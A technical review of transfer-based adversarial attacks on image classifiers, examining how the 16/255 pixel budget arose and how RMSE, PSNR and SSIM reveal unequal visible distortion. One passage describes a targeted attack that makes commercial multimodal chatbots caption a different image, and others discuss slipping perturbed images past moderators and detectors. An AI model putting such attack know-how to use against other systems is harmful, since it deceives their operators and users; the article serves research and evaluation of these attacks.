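# Comparing transfer attacks on image classifiers: equal norm budgets and visible distortion

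## Transfer attacks and the 16/255 pixel budget

An adversarial example is an image, usually an ordinary photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The alteration, called a perturbation, adds a small positive or negative number to each colour value in the picture, and a person may notice nothing odd. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gave an early demonstration with an image-recognition app on a phone. Through the camera, the app correctly identified a printed photograph of a washing machine but mislabelled printed copies that had been altered, although the researchers had built the perturbations without access to the app's model.

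With full access to a classifier (the white-box case), an attacker can calculate how the output responds to every colour value and adjust the picture accordingly. Without that access, the attacker can send the classifier many test images and learn from its outputs. A transfer attack needs neither full access to the target nor test queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a classifier the attacker does have, and then uses the finished image against the target model, whose internals remain unknown. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is appealing in practice because the attacker sends no failed attempts to the target, so there is no suspicious traffic to flag.

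Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries around a given image, according to Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) say in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples carry over to a second model, depending on the models and the data.

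The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. In an untargeted attack any wrong label counts. In a targeted attack the model has to produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, which is much harder. Images that a model gets wrong anyway would inflate the rate, so Dong and colleagues tested only on 1,000 photographs that their models classified correctly before the attack. One of their attacks, computed on a network called Inception v3, fooled that network on 100% of the images. Its success rate as a transfer attack, measured on a related network called Inception v4, was 22.8%.

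### What the budget allows

Anyone can fool a classifier by wrecking the picture, so an attack needs a limit. The most common one is the L-infinity budget, written epsilon or ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε,

where i runs over every colour value of every pixel. Preferred Networks, a company that entered a 2017 attack competition, put it in plainer words for its readers: an attack may change the red, green and blue values of each pixel only up to ε.

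Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 16 steps in either direction, about 6.3% of the full range. The budget is written as a fraction because many programs rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Papers that use the original scale give it as ε = 16. If a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 250, the attacker can set red anywhere from 104 to 136, green from 184 to 216, and blue from 234 to the maximum of 255. That allows 33 × 33 × 22 = 23,958 colours for this pixel. A pixel whose values are all at least 16 steps from either end of the scale has 33 options in each channel, or 35,937 colours.

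The same limit applies to every pixel. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size in the data set most often used for these tests, has 268,203 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them by 16 steps or change only a few.

### The iterative attack and five ways of changing it

Most transfer attacks descend from a one-step method that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It starts from the loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. The gradient of the loss, ∇J, tells the attacker for each colour value whether raising it would increase the loss, and how fast. FGSM keeps only the direction:

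x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

FGSM ignores the size of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. If the loss were linear near x, a change δ would raise it by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for value i. Each δᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε, so the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient. FGSM therefore changes nearly every value by ε.

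The loss is not really a straight line, and a single large step often misses. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues therefore split it into small ones, recomputing the gradient after each:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇J(x′ₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any colour value more than ε from the original, or outside 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. They used α = 1, with 20 steps at ε = 16. A red value of 120 whose gradient keeps the same sign rises to 136 after 16 steps, and clipping holds it there for the last four. If the sign keeps flipping, the value ends up in between. Others set the step size to ε/T for T steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that T such steps cannot exceed the budget. A variant called projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the original, so it needs the clipping.

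Taking more steps makes the attack much stronger on the surrogate but weaker on other models. In tests by Dong and colleagues, one-step FGSM computed on Inception v3 fooled that model on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. The iterative version fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share.

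Much of the later research is meant to fix this. Zhao and colleagues sort 23 attacks into five families by the part of the procedure each one changes.

- Gradient stabilization smooths the direction of travel. The momentum attack, MI or MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients, gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁, and steps along the sign of the total.
- Input augmentation computes the gradient on a transformed copy of the image. DI, for instance, resizes and pads the picture at random, so the perturbation has to keep working after such changes.
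- Feature disruption swaps the loss for one that pushes the image's features, at some intermediate layer of the surrogate, away from those of the original. FIA and NAA concentrate on the features that matter most to the model's decision.
- Surrogate refinement leaves the steps alone and alters the surrogate, on the assumption that a smoother model yields perturbations that transfer better.
- Learned generators drop the image-by-image search. CDA trains a separate network to produce perturbations, which takes additional data and training time beforehand.

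The gains can be large. With momentum and everything else unchanged, success against Inception v4 went from 22.8% to 48.8%.

### Where 16/255 came from

The budget of 16 appears in 2016, with a thin perceptual justification. Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for testing classifiers, with budgets from 2 to 128. At the high end, the one-step method made pictures unrecognisable even to people, while the iterative methods made finer changes. They then restricted all further experiments to budgets of 16 or less, because such perturbations "are only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and the attacks still caused plenty of errors in that range.

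That sentence is the researchers' own impression, and they cite no experiment with viewers to support it. It also describes only perturbations from FGSM and two simple iterative attacks. The momentum, feature and generator attacks that people now run under the same cap did not yet exist. Later the same year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which covers training ImageNet classifiers to resist attack, again used 16 as a ceiling. It recommended drawing ε at random for each training image, from a distribution truncated to the range 0 to 16, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

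Google Brain then organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. In the final round, 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attack programs were run against 107 defences on 5,000 unpublished images. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and gave the attack program that value. They then adjusted any returned image that exceeded the budget to fit within it, so exceeding it gave no advantage. An attack earned one point each time it fooled a defence on an image. Apart from the cap on ε, the scoring ignored how visible the changes were. The account of the rules by Kurakin and colleagues lists the four values without giving a reason for them.

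In the competition, 16/255 was the top of a range, and the final scores mixed all four budgets. A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks with the momentum method (its untargeted entry scored 0.78, against 0.35 for plain FGSM). In the team's paper on the method, Dong and colleagues set ε to 16 throughout their main comparisons. They describe adversarial noise in general as imperceptible to humans but offer no perceptual argument for 16. Later papers probably copied this set-up more than the competition rules. A budget of 16/255 may not have been necessary, since Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, reported that 12/255 gave similar results and that smaller budgets did somewhat worse.

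The same paper includes a sweep of ε from 1 to 40 against the ResNet-152 network. Success rose roughly linearly with ε for all three attacks tested, and fastest for the momentum method. The team concluded that the momentum method can reach a required success rate with a smaller, less visible perturbation, but this conclusion had little influence on how others compare attacks.

### Budgets in current use

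Researchers no longer all use the 16/255 cap. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks. TA-Bench halves the cap to 8/255, with the stated aim of keeping perturbations almost imperceptible. It uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of its target models classify correctly. It reports the target models' accuracy under attack instead of the attack success rate, which makes it easier to add new target models later.

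TA-Bench also tests attacks under an L2 limit of 5. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it limits the total amount of change but lets a few values change a lot. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a norm of 5 corresponds to a root mean square change (RMSE) of about 3.3/255. Dong and colleagues had also run L2 tests, with a limit of 16√N for an image of N colour values, which is the norm when every value changes by the full 16. Two attacks described only as "L2-bounded" in this literature can therefore have limits that differ almost fivefold.

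*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes lower still, allowing 4/255 for untargeted attacks, but returns to the older 16/255 for targeted attacks on the same 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. The budget evidently reflects the difficulty of the attack as well as what people can see, since the visibility of a change doesn't depend on which label the attacker wants.

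The older value is still used most clearly in attacks on multimodal models, the chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, published in May 2026, Yuan, Mao and colleagues compute perturbations on three openly available image encoders, with a default budget of 16/255, and send the altered images to commercial systems. Their targeted attack takes a source photograph, again from the 2017 competition, and tries to make the chatbot describe a different target photograph. The chatbot captions both the altered image and the target photograph, and another language model rates how similar the captions are. A rating above 0.5 counts as success.

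They also varied the pixel budget. The success rates here are averages over OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 image pairs.

| Budget | Largest change, as a share of the colour range | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 80.0% |

At TA-Bench's budget, the attack works on fewer than 30% of pairs, and at 4/255 it barely works. Yuan and colleagues place 32/255 far above what the field conventionally regards as imperceptible, and they treat 16/255 as acceptable by the same convention.

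In the sweep, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 added almost 32 points. In the main test at 16/255, on 1,000 pairs, the new attack beat its strongest rival by about 7 points on average over the same three chatbots. The budget can thus change an attack's score several times as much as a better method does. The order of the attacks changed less with the budget than their scores did, since the new attack stayed ahead at every budget tested, and its lead generally grew as the budget rose.

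There is good reason to hold ε fixed when comparing attacks, because if each research group chose its own, the attack with the largest ε would usually do best. Dong and colleagues left a class of older attacks out of their comparison for a related reason. Those attacks make the perturbation small as part of the search instead of obeying a limit, so they aren't guaranteed to stay within the cap.

Attacks held to the same ceiling can still change an image by different amounts. The same team noticed that momentum keeps the steps in a steady direction and so produces perturbations with a larger L2 norm, and suggested that this may be part of why they transfer. If so, some of momentum's advantage at 16/255 comes from changing the image more. The choice of ceiling may also favour some families of attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer attacks and found that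 FIA, NAA and some others that aim for semantically meaningful perturbations generally need higher budgets to stay strong. These attacks will therefore tend to be rated higher in tests at 16/255 than in tests at 4/255.

Zhao and colleagues object more directly to fixing a single norm in advance. They argue that this treats visibility as settled when it is half of what makes an attack good, and that transfer attacks need perturbations so large that a single norm is a poor guide to visibility. In their tests, attacks under the same cap differed dramatically in how visible they were, so an equal epsilon may not make a comparison fair.

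## What an L-infinity budget leaves free

An L-infinity budget doesn't limit how many colour values can change by the full amount or what pattern the changes form across the picture.

With a cap of 16 on a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, one attacker might change only the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, by 16 steps each. Another might change all 268,203 colour values by 16 steps. Both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 16, so an equal-budget comparison counts them as equally large. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives much the same pair of cases as an obvious counterexample to the idea that a shared cap makes attacks equally strong.

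### Measuring the whole perturbation

The root mean square change, or RMSE, takes every colour value into account:

RMSE = √( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N ),

where N is the number of colour values. This is the L2 norm divided by √N, and the division makes images of different sizes comparable. If every value changes by 16, each squared change is 256, so the mean is also 256 and the RMSE is 16. If only one pixel changes, its three squared changes add up to 768. Dividing that by 268,203 and taking the square root gives about 0.054, which is 299 times smaller.

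A colour value is saturated when its change has reached the full budget in either direction. With a budget of 16, if a share p of the values is saturated and the rest are unchanged, the RMSE is 16√p. Saturating a quarter of the values therefore gives an RMSE of 8, half the maximum.

Many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead, an older engineering measure for compressed images and video. It compares the largest possible colour value, 255, with the RMSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

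PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / RMSE²) = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by the full 16, the PSNR is 20 log10(255/16), or 24.05 dB. Halving the RMSE adds about 6 dB. For a single image, RMSE and PSNR can each be calculated from the other. For averages over many images, the conversion is only approximate because averaging logarithms isn't the same as taking the logarithm of an average.

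| Perturbation of a 299 by 299 image | Largest change | RMSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 16 in each channel | 16 | 0.05 | 73.6 dB |
| A quarter of all values changed by 16 | 16 | 8.0 | 30.1 dB |
| Half of all values changed by 16 | 16 | 11.3 | 27.1 dB |
| Every value changed by 16 | 16 | 16.0 | 24.05 dB |

The cap therefore guarantees only that the PSNR is at least 24.05 dB. Real attacks usually can't push it that low, since a pixel that is already almost white can't become 16 steps brighter.

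### How momentum fills the budget

Where an attack falls between these extremes depends largely on how consistently its steps move each colour value in the same direction. A common set-up for iterative attacks divides the budget of 16 into ten steps of 1.6. Because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, it moves every colour value up or down by 1.6. A value changes by the full 16 only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If one step goes the other way, the total change is 12.8, and if five go up and five go down, the value returns to where it started.

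As an idealised first case, suppose each step of 1.6 is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. The average change after ten steps is then zero, but its root-mean-square size is 5.06, because each step adds 1.6² = 2.56 to the mean square and ten steps add 25.6.

Now suppose that each colour value has a preferred direction and that each step follows it with a probability of 90%. The average step is 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.28, so ten steps move the value by 12.8 on average. The variance is 2.56 − 1.28² = 0.92 for one step and 9.2 for all ten, so the root mean square change is √(12.8² + 9.2), about 13.2.

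So the same cap, step size and number of steps can give an RMSE of about 5 or about 13. In real attacks the signs aren't independent draws, and the agreement rate varies between colour values, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the RMSE of any particular attack.

Momentum raises the agreement rate, because the sign of its running total flips only when new gradients outweigh what has accumulated. Dong and colleagues set the decay factor μ to 1, which makes the total a plain sum of all the gradients, each scaled to the same overall size. By the eighth step, a contrary gradient at a pixel has to outweigh the sum of the seven before it. They also found that, over 1,000 images, successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

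Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, ran the momentum attack with the same step schedule as the calculation, ten steps of 1.6/255. They report a PSNR of 26.92 dB, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 11.5. In the idealised model, an attack would reach that RMSE if about 84% of steps followed the preferred direction.

The number of steps also affects the RMSE. If each step's sign is an independent coin toss and the step size is 16/T, the RMSE after T steps is 16/√T, which falls from 16 for one step to 8 for four and about 5 for ten. This complicates the claim that extra steps hurt transfer through overfitting. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, the momentum attack kept a high success rate against other models, while the plain attack gradually got worse. But the plain attack's perturbation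 was probably shrinking as well, and their test doesn't separate the effect of a smaller perturbation from that of overfitting.

### Seven optimisers under one cap

Chen and colleagues compared seven optimisers to measure how much the size of the perturbation matters once the cap is fixed. An optimiser is a rule for turning a series of gradients into a series of steps. They tested plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Nesterov's variant of momentum, which jumps ahead along the accumulated direction and then corrects itself. They also tested Adam and two related methods, L-Adam and AdaBelief. Adam keeps a running record of past squared gradients and takes smaller steps for values that have already moved far. The seventh optimiser, M-SVAG, is momentum with a correction for the variance of the gradients.

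The attacks used 1,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set, skipping those that the surrogate misclassified. Each attack ran on four surrogates (VGG16, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121) with ε = 16. The victims were nine other networks, three of which had publicly available weights trained to resist attack. The success rate was the victims' average error rate, which includes photographs a victim would have misclassified without an attack. This background error is the same for attacks on the same photographs, so it shouldn't change the attacks' ranking much.

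The attacks didn't run for a fixed number of steps. Each stopped when the surrogate's loss reached a set value, so that every optimiser had solved the problem on the surrogate about equally well. The idea was to stop one attack from looking better only because it had been more thorough. (The value they give as an example, 0.03, is hard to square with an attack that tries to raise the loss on the correct label. A cross-entropy that low would mean the surrogate was still 97% confident in the right answer.)

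With this stopping rule, perturbations with a larger RMSE generally transferred better. The Adam family had the largest perturbations and the highest success rates, while momentum and Nesterov momentum had the lowest of both. The only exception was that plain gradient descent had a larger RMSE than M-SVAG but a lower success rate. The overall trend held for all four surrogates.

A correlation like this could have another cause, so Chen and colleagues then pushed the RMSE up deliberately. They added a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original image:

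L′ = L + γ‖x − x_orig‖₂, with γ > 0.

Each attack ran until the ordinary part of the loss, L, reached the same level as before. The perturbations were larger, and the attacks succeeded more often against the victim models for every optimiser on every surrogate.

Finally, they held the RMSE constant by tuning each optimiser's settings and stopping when the RMSE approached 15. For each surrogate, almost all of the optimisers then fooled the nine victims at about the same rate.

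### Which attacks fill the cap in ordinary use

Chen and colleagues also give typical values for well-known attacks at ε = 16. PGD usually has an RMSE of about 7. Adding ordinary or Nesterov momentum raises this by some 70%, to about 12. FGSM has an RMSE close to 16, about 130% more than PGD. In decibels, PGD is at about 31.2, the momentum variants at 26.6 and FGSM at just over 24.

They attribute PGD's low figure to the gradient, which is very large at a few pixels and small at most others. The link is probably indirect, because the sign step ignores the gradient's size. A gradient close to zero changes sign easily from one step to the next, and the steps at that pixel then cancel out.

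These figures seem to contradict the tests with the seven optimisers, in which momentum produced some of the smallest perturbations. Chen and colleagues don't reconcile the two, but the stopping rule probably explains much of the difference. Momentum converges quickly, so an attack that stops at a set loss may need only a few steps and leave most of the budget unused. In ordinary use the attack runs for ten steps even if it has already fooled the surrogate, and each further step in the same direction uses more of the budget. The update rule may also matter, because the one Chen and colleagues write down for their tests adds the gradient itself, whereas the standard momentum attack adds only its sign.

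So momentum doesn't have a fixed RMSE, and a statement like "momentum makes perturbations bigger" holds only for a given schedule of steps.

Their figures also suggest another reason why FGSM transfers better than PGD, which is simply that it changes the picture more.

### How much of transfer size can explain

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found similar evidence in commercial systems. They attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack settings with 200 photographs for each task. In the object-recognition task, the correlation between a perturbation's L2 norm and the misclassification rate exceeded 0.8. For the L-infinity norm it was at most 0.41, and they attribute most of that to the link between the two norms. FGSM again outperformed PGD.

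They then tried an attack that uses no gradients. It changes every colour value by plus or minus 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the signs at random, and repeats this until the result fools the surrogate, up to 1,000 times. These images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. Many of the gradient-based attacks with the same cap did worse.

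There are reasons for caution about these results. Many of the attacks in the study had the same L-infinity budget, and a quantity that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Several of the attacks with small L2 norms, such as Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so it isn't surprising that the change fails on a different model. The random noise was also heavy. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, well above 16, and gives a PSNR of 20 dB. Some of the errors may come from ordinary image degradation, which had little to do with the surrogate's screening.

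Chen and colleagues say that only the RMSE varied when they raised it, but the extra term in the loss also changes the route the attack takes and therefore the final pattern. The flat result at an RMSE of 15 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 is so close to the maximum. The mean squared change has to be 225 out of a possible 256, so at most 12% of the colour values can stay unchanged. The optimisers could still differ in which values they raised or lowered, but hardly at all in how they distributed the size of the change. A comparison at an RMSE of 7 or 12, where attacks normally operate, would have been a harder test.

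The direction of a perturbation evidently matters a good deal, as well as its size. FGSM has close to the largest RMSE that the cap allows, so hardly anything should beat it if size explained nearly everything. Yet the momentum attack clearly outperformed it in tests by Dong and colleagues. The momentum attack chooses its signs from ten gradients along the way, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image.

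The larger gap is that Chen and colleagues varied only the optimiser. All seven of their attacks follow the gradient of the ordinary loss on an unaltered surrogate. They didn't test attacks that transform the input, disrupt intermediate features, refine the surrogate or train a generator. Their results support the claim that a larger RMSE accounts for much of the difference between optimisers, but they don't show that it accounts for the gains of the other families. DI is a counterexample, since in tests by Dai and colleagues it had almost the same PSNR as the momentum attack but a success rate of 57.1%, compared with 42.9% (both averages include the surrogate).

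Dai and colleagues also show that an attack can reduce its RMSE without losing transfer. Their add-on changes only how an attack turns its gradients into steps, and it includes a penalty meant to discourage saturation. Applied to the momentum attack, it raised the PSNR from 26.92 to 29.48 dB, lowering the RMSE from about 11.5 to about 8.6. The success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. With or without the add-on, the largest change was the full 16 in most cases, so an equal-budget comparison wouldn't show any difference in size. Dai and colleagues suggest fewer saturated values as a plausible explanation for the lower RMSE, but they don't report a count.

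A fairer test would match the amount of change image by image. An attack may use much less than its budget, so equal budgets don't ensure equal amounts of change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this matching for the L1 norm, which is the sum of all absolute changes. It compares attacks that have only an L1 budget with versions that have an additional cap. For each image on which the capped version succeeds, the study records how much that version changed the image, then reruns the uncapped version on the same image with that amount as its whole budget. If the two perturbations still differ in structure, the amount of change can't be the only reason. Researchers could do the same with RMSE, for example by matching DI to the momentum attack on every photograph and then comparing how often they succeed.

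### Reporting both norms

Chen and colleagues recommend measuring every attack by both the L-infinity and L2 norms. They suggest that a fair comparison under a fixed L-infinity cap should, at a minimum, also hold the L2 distance equal and report the RMSE. Otherwise an attacker can improve the success rate by making the perturbation more visible while staying within the cap.

Neither norm is enough by itself. Turning one black pixel white in a 299 by 299 photograph gives an RMSE of only 255/299, or 0.85. Raising every colour value in the picture by one step gives a higher RMSE, 1.0, although hardly anyone would notice it. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) calls the one-pixel attack, which can change its pixel by any amount, arguably one of the most visible of all. An L-infinity cap rules out the white dot, and an L2 limit rules out changing every colour value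 by 16.

A practical difficulty with the proposal is that holding the RMSE equal means choosing a value, and the choice affects the attacks differently. At an RMSE of 7, the momentum attack would have to reduce its usual change by over 40%, while at 12, PGD would have to make much larger changes than usual. Reporting the RMSE next to the success rate avoids the choice, but readers must then decide how many points of success a larger perturbation is worth. Chen and colleagues present their proposal as a first step and mention other measures that could matter, including the number of changed pixels and the structural index SSIM.

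### Equal size, different patterns

Two perturbations with the same L-infinity norm and the same RMSE can still look quite different, because both measures ignore where the changes are in the image. Randomly shuffling a perturbation's changes among the pixels can greatly alter how the picture looks, but it leaves both values the same, apart from a little clipping at black and white.

Changing every colour value by 16 gives an RMSE of 16 and a PSNR of 24.05 dB, but the visible result depends on which values are raised and which are lowered. Adding 16 everywhere gives a slightly brighter photograph, which most people would accept as normal unless they saw the original next to it. Adding 16 in some broad patches and subtracting it in others gives blotches. Choosing the sign separately for each colour value gives fine coloured speckle, like the noise in a photograph taken in poor light.

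Human sensitivity to a pattern depends on how coarse or fine it is. Researchers measure this with striped gratings, whose fineness is given in light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. According to *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, sensitivity peaks on average at or near 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. Sensitivity drops sharply for finer patterns and more gently for coarser ones.

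On a desktop monitor viewed from about 60 centimetres, one degree covers roughly 40 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide then have 20 cycles per degree, well past the peak of the curve, where it falls steeply. Stripes five pixels wide have 4 cycles per degree, right at the peak, so they should be much easier to see at equal RMSE. Random speckle mixes all frequencies, so some of it remains visible. When the image is enlarged four times, the one-pixel stripes have 5 cycles per degree. A perturbation that is hard to see in a thumbnail may therefore be obvious when the same pixels are enlarged to fill the screen.

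In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) broke the perturbation of a momentum transfer attack down into waves of different frequencies and let the attack use only the lowest, 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 components, or about 18% of the total. They found the resulting perturbations perceptible at an L-infinity cap of 16/255, but describe those of the unrestricted attack as imperceptible at the same cap and even at 32/255. They therefore question the L-infinity norm as a measure of distortion.

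They judged by looking at example images and held only the cap equal, so the coarse perturbations may also have differed in RMSE. The coarse attack worked much better than the unrestricted one against models trained to resist attack, but it didn't improve transfer between ordinary models. An attacker facing a defended model thus has a reason to choose a more visible pattern, and neither the cap nor the RMSE penalises that choice.

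The visibility of a perturbation depends as much on the image as on the perturbation itself. Speckle that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in gravel. Vision scientists call this masking, and *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates it with patches of noise on noisy backgrounds. A patch appears to have less contrast when the background of similar texture is stronger.

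*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) defines a distance measure that multiplies the size of each pixel's change by the pixel's sensitivity, which is high where neighbouring values hardly vary and low where they vary a lot. In its example, changes to a cluttered desk draw less attention than changes to a black bag on the floor. Perturbations with the same RMSE can therefore count as small or large distortions, depending on which pixels the attacker changes.

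Zhang and colleagues instead build the pattern into the attack by linking each pixel to nearby pixels of similar colour and forcing linked pixels to change by similar amounts. The perturbation is therefore smooth where the photograph is smooth, but it can be noisy in textured areas and change abruptly at the edges of objects. In white-box tests, this attack succeeded as often as the attack it was based on, with lower L2 distortion. They also wrote a program that exaggerates small irregularities in an image without needing the original. It exposed the patterns left by several popular attacks, but their own attack's pattern stayed hidden in the examples they show.

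Coarse changes are not always easier to see than fine ones. *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* tested people on distortions that scramble a picture's local structure instead of adding noise to it. These too were harder to detect in images with a lot of texture. But the coarse-grained distortions were the hardest to detect, the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues saw with added perturbations.

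## What stealthiness means and how image metrics measure it

Papers on transfer attacks often describe a perturbation as imperceptible or stealthy without specifying who looks at the image and what they can compare it with. The words cover at least four different properties:

- A viewer who has the original next to the altered image can't see a difference. This is imperceptibility in the strict sense.
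- A viewer who has only the altered image doesn't notice that anyone has changed it.
- The image has good quality, with no obvious noise, blur or blotches.
- An automatic detector doesn't flag the image.

A content moderator normally sees only the uploaded picture, so an attacker trying to get past one doesn't need the perturbation to be strictly imperceptible. Imperceptibility matters more when the viewer has the original. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds perturbations to personal photographs to stop other people from turning them into fake videos, and the owner may well compare the perturbed photograph with the original.

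An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, brightening every pixel by 16 is noticeable only next to the original. Extra speckle in an old, grainy phone picture may not arouse suspicion, even though the image quality is poor.

The attack in *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes only the pixels along two crossing diagonal lines, about 1% of the image, by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (64 steps out of 255). Even if every colour value on the lines changed by the full amount, the RMSE would be only 6.5. PGD at 16/255 has a higher RMSE, about 7 according to Chen and colleagues and about 10 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The XSPA change is therefore small on average, and Hu and colleagues call it imperceptible. But when GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, rated how natural the pictures looked on a 4-point scale, the average fell from 3.65 for the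 originals to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the attacked versions. Those ratings come from a model, not from people, but a person might well notice a faint X across a photograph too.

Images can also fool a model while looking visibly worse. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. It measures each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random AI-generated image a higher score than a random real one. At 16/255, perturbations computed on other detectors reduced AUROC by 55% to 98%. The same images had clearly measurable structural changes, and Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling them imperceptible.

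The detectors in that case were the targets of the attack. A defender could also build a detector that looks for traces of the attack itself. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, from the altered image alone. It was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it identified the attacks that use learned generators every time. The test contained no unaltered photographs, so it shows that attacks leave distinctive traces but not how often a detector would catch them in practice. A defender could also notice an attack from a sudden run of identical labels, without examining the images. The classifier labelled almost every photograph altered by CDA, one of the generator attacks, as "harp".

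### SSIM and colour difference

Researchers usually measure stealthiness with formulas because testing people is slow. SSIM, CIEDE2000, LPIPS and DISTS compare an altered image with its original. NIQE scores a single image on its own, and FID compares two sets of images.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in both images. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered image,

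SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is the average value in a window and σ² is the variance. The covariance σₓᵧ measures how closely the values in the two windows rise and fall together. The constants c₁ and c₂, normally 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, prevent division by numbers close to zero. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The final score is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 for identical images.

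This can rank perturbations in the opposite order from PSNR, which depends only on the RMSE. For example, two perturbations with the same cap of 16 could be applied to a window with an average of 120 and a variance of 100. Perturbation A adds 16 to every value. Perturbation B changes a quarter of the values by 16, up or down at random.

With A, the average rises from 120 to 136, but the variance and covariance stay at 100. The contrast and pattern part is exactly 1, so

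SSIM = (2 · 120 · 136 + 6.5) / (120² + 136² + 6.5) = 0.992.

With B, the changes average out to zero, so the brightness part is 1. The changes have a variance of 64 and no relation to the picture. The window's variance therefore rises to 164, while the covariance stays at 100:

SSIM = (2 · 100 + 58.5) / (100 + 164 + 58.5) = 0.802.

| Perturbation | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
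| A: every value raised by 16 | 16 | 24.05 dB | 0.992 |
| B: a quarter of values changed by 16 at random | 16 | 30.1 dB | 0.802 |

B scores better on PSNR, but A scores better on SSIM. SSIM's ranking is probably right for a viewer who doesn't have the original, because A only looks like a slightly longer exposure. A viewer who can compare them with the original may see both changes.

SSIM also reflects some of the masking that makes noise harder to see in texture. The speckle in B gives an SSIM of 0.98 in a window with a variance of 1,600, which gravel might have, but 0.51 in a nearly flat patch of sky with a variance of 4. The same change in brightness lowers SSIM more in a dark window than in a bright one. If A raises a window's average from 20 to 36, the SSIM is 0.85.

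Real attacks can produce the same disagreement. RFA computes its perturbation on a surrogate trained to resist attack. In tests by Zhao and colleagues at a norm budget of 16/255, RFA had a PSNR of 24.5 dB and PGD had 28.1 dB, so RFA changed the images more. But RFA had the better SSIM, 0.751 against 0.714. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RFA makes mostly smooth changes that don't break up the image's structures.

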